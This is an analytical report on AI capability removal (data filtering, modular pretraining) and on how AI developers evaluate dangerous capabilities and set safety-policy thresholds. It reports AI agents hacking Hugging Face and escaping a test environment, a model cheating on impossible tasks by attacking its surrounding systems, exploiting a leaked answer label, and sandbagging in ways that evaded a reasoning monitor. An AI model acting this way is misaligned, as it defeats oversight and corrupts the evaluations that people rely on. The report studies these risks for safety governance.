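These experiments used models from May 2025 or earlier, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken skilled human persuaders in written conversation. For a safety strategy, it matters more that persuasion depends so much on things other than scale, because a regulator that tested only the largest models could miss a persuasive system built around a much smaller one.

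### Removing knowledge from the training data

Researchers first tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models that had already learned it. This approach, called unlearning, usually consists of a short period of extra training on examples of what the model should forget. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing unlearning methods. Even harmless training, such as a company adapting a model to its own business, can accidentally restore the knowledge. This is probably because unlearning suppresses the knowledge but leaves most of it in the model.

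Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge during training. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read about 24,000 scientific documents on dangerous areas of biology and extract a list of terms characteristic of them. A simple program then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90 percent of documents were not flagged and went straight into the training set. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted all the flagged documents. In a milder version, for the last part of the training data, they passed the flagged documents to a small classifier trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology, which restored many of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

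They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. They tested the models on a public benchmark about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of its multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of them right. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

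The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Much of the effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

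The qualification "unrelated" is important because the researchers' test of ordinary high-school and college biology left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the dangerous material. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses may be of little use to someone developing a vaccine, and the experiment was not designed to measure that loss of usefulness. The models were also weak by the standards of 2025, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to help someone whose experiment had failed.

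The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone else supplied. When the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, they could answer correctly. They had lost certain facts but could still understand biology. A developer can therefore keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted scientists. But filtering gives much less protection against someone who already has the documents and needs help understanding them. Circuit breaking, a type of unlearning, protected better against this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone.

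### Confining knowledge to parts that can be switched off

Filtering is also inflexible. A developer that wanted one version of a model for virologists, another for security researchers and a third for everyone else would have to train three models. Newer methods try to put each kind of knowledge in its own part of a single model, so that the developer can switch that part off.

A neural network learns by making small adjustments to its parameters after each batch of text. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer labels the text by subject and uses the labels to control which parameters each batch can adjust. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a method called GRAM. In each layer of the network, they add a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main block, or core.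 For an input x, the combined output is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on ordinary text, the core always learns. Occasionally a random module is on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can turn the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public. Four modules allow 2⁴, or 16, different combinations from a single training run.

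Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. This model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much computing power to train. They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the subjects that had been switched off, but stayed close to it on the rest. This is encouraging, because the leading developers would have little use for a method that worked less well on larger models.

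The removal is incomplete. Roland and colleagues measure it by comparing how well a model predicts text on a subject with how well an ordinary model did at earlier points in its training. In an experiment with children's stories, the model predicted text on one of the removed topics as well as the ordinary model had after 61 percent of its training. A filtered model matched the ordinary model at 65 percent, so filtering did no better. Much of what remains is probably general knowledge of language, which helps with any text. But this measure can't show whether a malicious user would still get useful help.

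GRAM has a clearer advantage when some of the labels are missing, as they would be in any very large collection of text. With half the training data unlabelled, the average figure for removed subjects was 60 percent with GRAM and 85 percent with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. With GRAM, the virology module has already begun to specialise, so it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from those papers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a related method that also tolerated labelling mistakes. When used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge, although it made training somewhat less efficient.

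An October 2026 paper, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. During training, hazardous text can change only certain designated experts. The other experts train on general text with the designated ones switched off, so the hazardous knowledge they already have gradually fades. The developer can then remove the designated experts. Because the method starts with a model that already has the knowledge, the developer could avoid training a new one from scratch.

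All these methods require people to identify which text belongs to the dangerous ability. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible by any method. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant.

### Whether facts are easier to separate than skills

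So far, researchers have had the most success at removing bodies of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of the training documents. A developer can find and delete those documents. No similarly small set of documents teaches reasoning and planning, which a model can learn from legal arguments, recipes, football commentary and almost anything else.

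O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Attempts to filter out toxic text fit this explanation, since models trained without such text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues did not test skills such as planning or debugging, so extending their explanation to those is a reasonable guess.

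The GRAM experiments do not clearly show that skills can be removed too, although two of the modules covered cybersecurity and Lisp. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, which is very different from practising attacks on computer systems. With the Lisp module off, the core still had everything it had learned from other programming languages, so removing Lisp was closer to removing knowledge of one language than removing the ability to program.

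Persuasion is hard to fit into a simple rule because it is a skill, yet the researchers raised it without improving the underlying model. They did not try to remove it, which might be much harder, because a model that can collect facts and arrange them into an argument already has most of what it needs to persuade people.

Many dangerous tasks require both facts and skills. Filtering could deny someone some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, but a model with good general reasoning might still help them troubleshoot if they found the facts elsewhere. Developers have less to filter out for hacking, because so much of it is programming skill that customers want. This helps explain why Anthropic restricts access to its models' strongest hacking abilities instead of trying to remove them.

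The view that facts are easier to separate could be wrong in two ways. A much larger model might work out the missing biology from the chemistry and genetics that the filter left in. Larger models did not recover the removed subjects in the GRAM experiments, but those models had at most 5 billion parameters, and the experiments measured how well they predicted text, not how well they solved problems. Evidence that filtering out dangerous virology does equal damage to legitimate vaccine research would also count against the view.

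A developer could, however, try to build a strong programming model that can't write exploits. It might confine all training in attacking software to a removable module, switch the module off, and test whether the model still fixed ordinary bugs as well as before. If it did, and exploit writing stayed near zero after determined attempts to restore it, hacking would be much more separable than the history of Mythos Preview suggests. Anthropic's account of how that model acquired its skill would still be true, but other developers would not have to accept hacking skill along with programming skill.

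## What each approach asks safety evaluations to measure

A developer that can't keep a dangerous ability out of a model has to measure how strong that ability is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, has results from both tests of specific dangers and general measures of ability. The two kinds of results suggest quite different amounts of change since OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

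### From a threat to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how testers derive a numerical measure from such a harm.

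OpenAI starts with a threat model, which at the High level is a novice making a known biological weapon with the model's help. It then asks what stops novices now, and hypothesizes that a main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed and knowing the tricks people learn by doing the work and rarely write down.

Testers then need a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar skill. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

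A score on these 156 questions means little without a human baseline, so OpenAI gave them to 12 other experts with PhDs. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent. This became the indicative threshold, set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability level. Astra scored 48.4 percent.

In the last step, staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. It bases its judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score above one indicative threshold doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

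The weakest step in this example is the inference from the proxy to the threat. A model that outscores experts on written questions contains information a novice lacks, but a novice might still be unable to follow its advice at a laboratory bench. OpenAI accepts that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

General measures leave out most of these steps. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines results in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. An AGI test adds a comparison with people. Testers don't have to identify an attacker or an obstacle for either one, which helps when nobody knows what the danger will be. But a developer can't tell from the score which precaution to take.

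### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, based mainly on four tests of laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
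| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct. But OpenAI thinks the last two may have become too easy to be informative and is considering dropping them, which would leave one test above its threshold and one below. OpenAI describes the High rating as precautionary, which seems right for evidence this mixed.

A Critical rating in biology would require a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI focused on one likely obstacle, designing something new. Its longest-running test of this uses AAV, a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, with measurements of how well each one packages its contents, and must predict the results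 for 1,100 others. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than random.

| Design test | Indicative threshold for Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV shell packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 |

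Astra did not reach any of these thresholds, and on the last test it did worse than its predecessor. The thresholds are less firmly based than those for the High level because OpenAI had no scores from human experts to compare with. For the last three tests, it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

In cybersecurity, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. One way to meet that definition is to find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in many well-defended systems without human help. The automated tests showed large gains, according to the system card and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

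| Hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same kind of test with flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

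A later appendix to the system card gives 31.5 percent for Astra on the recent flaws, which is still far above 5.5.

Most of these tests start from a flaw that someone has already found, whereas the Critical definition requires a model to find new ones. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but contributed no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

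Tests by an outside company, Irregular, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, so the set-up may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition refers to "many" systems. The Critical rating therefore went somewhat beyond the evidence and erred on the side of caution.

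Astra's remaining rating, for AI self-improvement, was below High. OpenAI defines High as an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. In the test closest to daily research, Astra tracked down 32 of 41 real bugs (78 percent) that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. This was below the indicative threshold. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show that it can run training at the largest scale.

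This rating is harder to check than the other two because its definition concerns how much faster researchers work, while the tests measure how well the model does set tasks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to use both test scores and information about how much AI is speeding up its own research. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. The self-improvement section of Astra's card doesn't describe any outside evaluators either.

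Astra thus improved very unevenly on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate on recent browser flaws rose about sevenfold, while its result on the AAV test did not change. Gains on different tests are hard to compare because scores have no natural unit, but an unchanged score means no gain on any scale. Astra did improve on some other biology tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, asked models to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69 percent. That task involves a lot of programming, which may have helped Astra. Astra also got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, but it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens.

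### Which judgement led to precautions

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would be reasonable to call the model the first AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he had once predicted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

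By then the main precautions were in place. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, isolated its testing environments and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

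Before the rating, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks as a precaution after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, although Astra was not involved. The hacking assessment determined what OpenAI did next, while the AGI remark did not lead to any announced safeguard.

A serious version of the single-threshold approach would specify a test, so it would be unfair to judge the approach by a remark at a press briefing. But the general measures available at the time disagreed. In OpenAI's launch figures, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and behind three Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning to handle unfamiliar environments, the score rose from 7.8 percent to 99.9 percent. A developer that had tied its precautions to the index would have seen almost no change in that score.

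An index score also depends on what the index contains. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53, apparently on a revised version of the index. That put it level with Claude Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each approach misses

Suppose an attack has three steps and fails unless all three succeed. If the steps are independent, the attack's chance of success is the product of the three success rates. The table compares that chance with the average of the three rates, which a general index might report, and with a list of the abilities at 0.8 or above.

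| Success rates | Whole attack | Average | Abilities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 8% | 0.63 | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 41% | 0.77 | 2 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 42% | 0.75 | 0 |

When the weakest ability improves from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack becomes five times as likely to succeed, but the average rises only from 0.63 to 0.77. The list stays the same, because the same two abilities were already over the threshold. The third model is the most dangerous of the three, but the list flags none of its abilities.

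A tester who knows which step is the obstacle can set a threshold for that step alone, as OpenAI tries to do with laboratory skill. This would catch the improvement from 0.1 to 0.5, but it would not help with the third model, which has no particular weak point. The most reliable approach is to test the whole attack at once, as OpenAI did with the browser. Testers can do this for hacking by attacking software in a laboratory, but they can't do it for releasing a pathogen.

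The danger also depends on who is using the model. If a skilled person can do the third step with a success rate of 0.9, the chance of completing the whole task with the first model rises from 8 percent to 73 percent. In that case, the list's warning about the model's two strong abilities was correct. The threat model therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the harm.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak step. An attacker who can try the third step ten times, with an independent 0.1 chance each time, will succeed at it 65 percent of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 53 percent of the time. In practice the attempts are rarely independent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt. If it had the same independent chance on every task and every attempt, it would have solved about 96 percent within four attempts. It solved only 68.7 percent, presumably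 because there were some tasks it could not solve however often it tried. Retrying is also much easier in hacking than in biology, where each failed experiment uses up time and materials.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of specific tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of and some known ones. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability is that testers can measure something that closely follows its potential for severe harm. This is sensible for a testing programme, but it excludes serious dangers that are hard to measure. For example, OpenAI deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse rather than by tracking it.

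Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, found a related gap in Anthropic's first safety framework, which defined a catastrophe as something an AI model directly caused. An attacker might combine several models that were each below the danger threshold, or AI might contribute indirectly, for instance by setting off an arms race between countries. Kasirzadeh adds that red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depends on the testers' skill and imagination. A general measure would not identify these dangers either, but a broad rise in scores would give people a reason to look for new ones.

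Listing a danger is also not enough to prevent it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model that was skilled at hacking and could work alone for long periods might get past the barriers around it. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. OpenAI then built a test in which a model faces an extremely hard or impossible hacking task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The test measures the propensity to cheat, and a hacking score would not have revealed this difference, since Astra is the better hacker.

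### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The result shows that Astra is good at this kind of task, but it doesn't show how much harder a task Astra could manage or whether the next model will be better. OpenAI has dropped two older hacking tests because they were saturated. General tests have the same problem, and ARC-AGI-3 will be of little use for measuring Astra's successors.

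Older tests may also measure memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The test on flaws from June to August 2026 avoids this problem because those flaws became public after Astra's training data ended.

Faults in a test can be hard to spot. In a protein-design test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidates would stick to a target. Exactly one always did. This was meant to be hidden from the model, but some early versions of OpenAI's models worked it out from a label in the computer environment that included the phrase "single_true". Guessing with this information would score about 20 percent, and the indicative threshold for a dangerous level of skill was only 30 percent.

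Weak elicitation produces the opposite error, often because the model refuses to answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scored 63 percent, well under the 80 percent threshold, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. OpenAI counted those as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent, an upper limit. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which on OpenAI's figures would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86 percent, still above the threshold. For the design tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse.

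The tools and settings around a model also affect its score. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up in which OpenAI had changed two settings. Forlini reports that it scored 66 percent with the test's standard set-up. Both scores are far above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only the first would meet a 90 percent threshold for AGI.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hid any ability in its real evaluations. But OpenAI concludes that its evaluators probably could not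 reliably catch a model that was hiding ability. This weakens both approaches, since a model that can fake a low biology score can presumably fake a low general score too.

### General benchmarks as a trigger for specific tests

Google combines the two approaches. Under its framework, which also covers Google DeepMind's models, staff normally test each new leading model for a list of specific dangers before its first release outside the company. Repeating these tests for every update would be expensive, so staff first check whether the update has meaningfully changed what the model can do. They consider the model's size, origins, kinds of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run short versions of the specific tests. If the change could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk, they repeat the full assessment.

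Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust these thresholds.

The specific assessments also cover acting independently, using tools, reasoning and understanding science, which all contribute to many dangers. A list of separate dangers can easily understate the importance of these abilities. If better reasoning raises the success rate at each of three steps from 60 to 75 percent, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 22 to 42 percent.

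Using general benchmarks as a trigger makes sense because scores tend to rise together. A large general improvement is a good reason to check for specific dangers, and a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing. The greater risk is that a dangerous ability improves while the general score stays flat. If Astra had been a minor update to GPT-5.6 Sol, and staff had looked only at the index on which it gained 0.3 points, they would have had no reason to repeat the hacking tests. Google's procedure is less vulnerable to this because staff look at several kinds of evidence, and a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would probably have prompted a closer look. It would be safer still if a large gain on any one benchmark triggered the tests for specific dangers, regardless of how little the average changed.

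OpenAI took a similar shortcut within biology when it skipped the Critical-level tests for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. That was reasonable given Luna's scores, but a model that is weaker overall can still do better on a particular test. GPT-6 Sol, another cheaper model in the same family, outscored Astra on two of the four design tests, although the margins were small enough to be chance. Automated tests cost much less than expert trials, so a developer could run at least a short version of each automated test on every new model, whatever its general scores.

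## Capability thresholds in company safety policies and in law

Test results protect people only if a policy ties them to decisions. Anthropic published the first such policy for frontier AI and released nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first version, Anthropic graded whole models. The policy now lists separate dangers, although one entry is close to a general threshold.

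### How Anthropic's ladder came apart

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy, and either one triggered all the ASL-3 safeguards. Staff tested for each danger separately but gave the model a single level, as if the dangers would emerge at about the same time. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it better understood what such models would be like.

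Anthropic stopped using "ASL" (AI Safety Level) for models in October 2024 and kept it for groups of safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model that crossed a threshold in one area could then get stricter safeguards against that danger without moving up a level in every area.

The same revision changed the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, keep running and adapt. Crossing the threshold had automatically called for stronger safeguards, but the revision made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic conceded that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. Anthropic (2026) notes on its page of policy updates that one benchmark for autonomy was whether a model could do tasks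 that take an expert two to eight hours. A good programming assistant might pass that benchmark, so it is hard to say which harm the extra safeguards would have prevented.

Anthropic also made the policy less precise. The first version required a safety margin large enough that developers could scale a model up sixfold before it reached a dangerous level. After a year, Anthropic decided that nobody could predict such margins with confidence. Its review of that year found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason in writing. These lapses were small, but they show that a detailed rule can quickly require more than testers know how to do.

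In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By then it had separate thresholds for helping novices with weapons, helping state weapons programmes, automating junior research work and dramatically speeding up AI progress. It had no reason to expect a model to cross any two of them at once.

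Considering one threat at a time can also justify weaker safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the biological threat involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. The reasoning is sound for that threat, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

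### What version 3 asks for

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy included a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change.

Anthropic's models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more. Its results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a threshold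 had been crossed.

The other reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were also more than any one company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and says nobody can currently achieve it.

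The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known biological or chemical weapons for people with basic technical training | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections, such as filters on dangerous requests | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
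| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | The same, even for well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, propensities and monitoring | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
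| Automated research in key fields | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development and outside review | All of this to a higher standard, including against malicious insiders |

The right-hand column calls for arguments, whereas earlier versions specified controls. Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and a list written years ahead may well include the wrong ones. But a list is easier to check than an argument. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge.

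The misalignment threshold is unusual because a model can cross it without becoming more capable. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately skilled at acting independently and concealing what they do. The same model might be below the threshold in a customer-service chat and above it inside Anthropic, where it could influence how the company trains the model's successor.

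Much more depends on the threshold in the last row than on the others. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic has to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only for such models. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety that it can't yet match. After spending two years breaking up its ladder into separate thresholds, Anthropic attached its strongest promises to one broad threshold, partly because automated AI research could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

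The wording of the thresholds is still changing. Three of the four updates between April and July 2026 changed or clarified a threshold's definition. Version 3 had made a more significant change in February 2026, when it removed Anthropic's lower threshold for automating research and kept a higher one. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. However, Anthropic had already published the kind of sabotage report that crossing the lower threshold would have required.

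In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, describes taking such policies seriously but no longer literally. Mowshowitz expects a developer to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, but thinks the developer would probably act on an obvious danger that its thresholds had missed. This seems a fair description of Anthropic's conduct so far, though it differs greatly from the original idea of an if-then commitment.

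### Where the companies' lists differ

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also work from lists, and there is agreement on biology and on AI research:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Two levels, High and Critical | Yes, together with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyber | None | High and Critical | Yes |
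| Persuasion or manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Misalignment | Yes, based partly on how people use the model | No threshold, but research on related abilities | Yes, for models that might undermine human control |
| AI research | Yes | High and Critical | Yes |

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy in its first framework, published in December 2023. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, after adopting stricter conditions for tracking a capability. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these conditions badly because a propaganda campaign usually works gradually, and its opponents can expose it and argue back.

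Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion five months later and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lend some support to both companies. Models can persuade people, but this ability depends so much on factors other than size that testing only the largest models reveals little about what a propagandist could build. Google DeepMind's choice still looks better, because usage rules mainly help once somebody has started misusing a model, whereas a threshold at least obliges the company to keep testing.

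The missing cyber row is stranger, because hacking has changed Anthropic's behaviour more than any other capability, as with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no chapter or rating for cyber, yet cyber accounts for more of the changes in it than anything else.

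Anthropic has not explained the omission. Its older policy never made cyber operations a formal threshold. It listed them only as a capability under assessment, and version 3 removed that listing. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company may think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. The definitions of harm make this plausible. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a lower bar, so a large attack on hospitals or banks could plausibly meet it and still fall well short of Anthropic's.

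Mowshowitz understands this argument but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with cyber risk anyway. Hacking also contributes to dangers that are on the list, since it would help an AI system sabotage its developer. Leaving hacking out means that Anthropic makes some of its most important release decisions without a published threshold for outsiders to compare them with.

The gap is smaller than the table suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company, including Anthropic, has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law covers cyber offence, which fills a gap in the company's voluntary policy.

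Unlike the other companies, OpenAI sets no threshold for misalignment. It treats abilities such as hiding skill during tests and undermining safeguards as research subjects, with no level at which stronger precautions become mandatory. That looks like a serious gap after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. OpenAI did monitor GPT-6 Astra's actions more closely, but because of the model's cyber rating. A model with a strong tendency to evade control but only average hacking skill would not have triggered the same precautions.

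### Objections from MIRI, GovAI and METR

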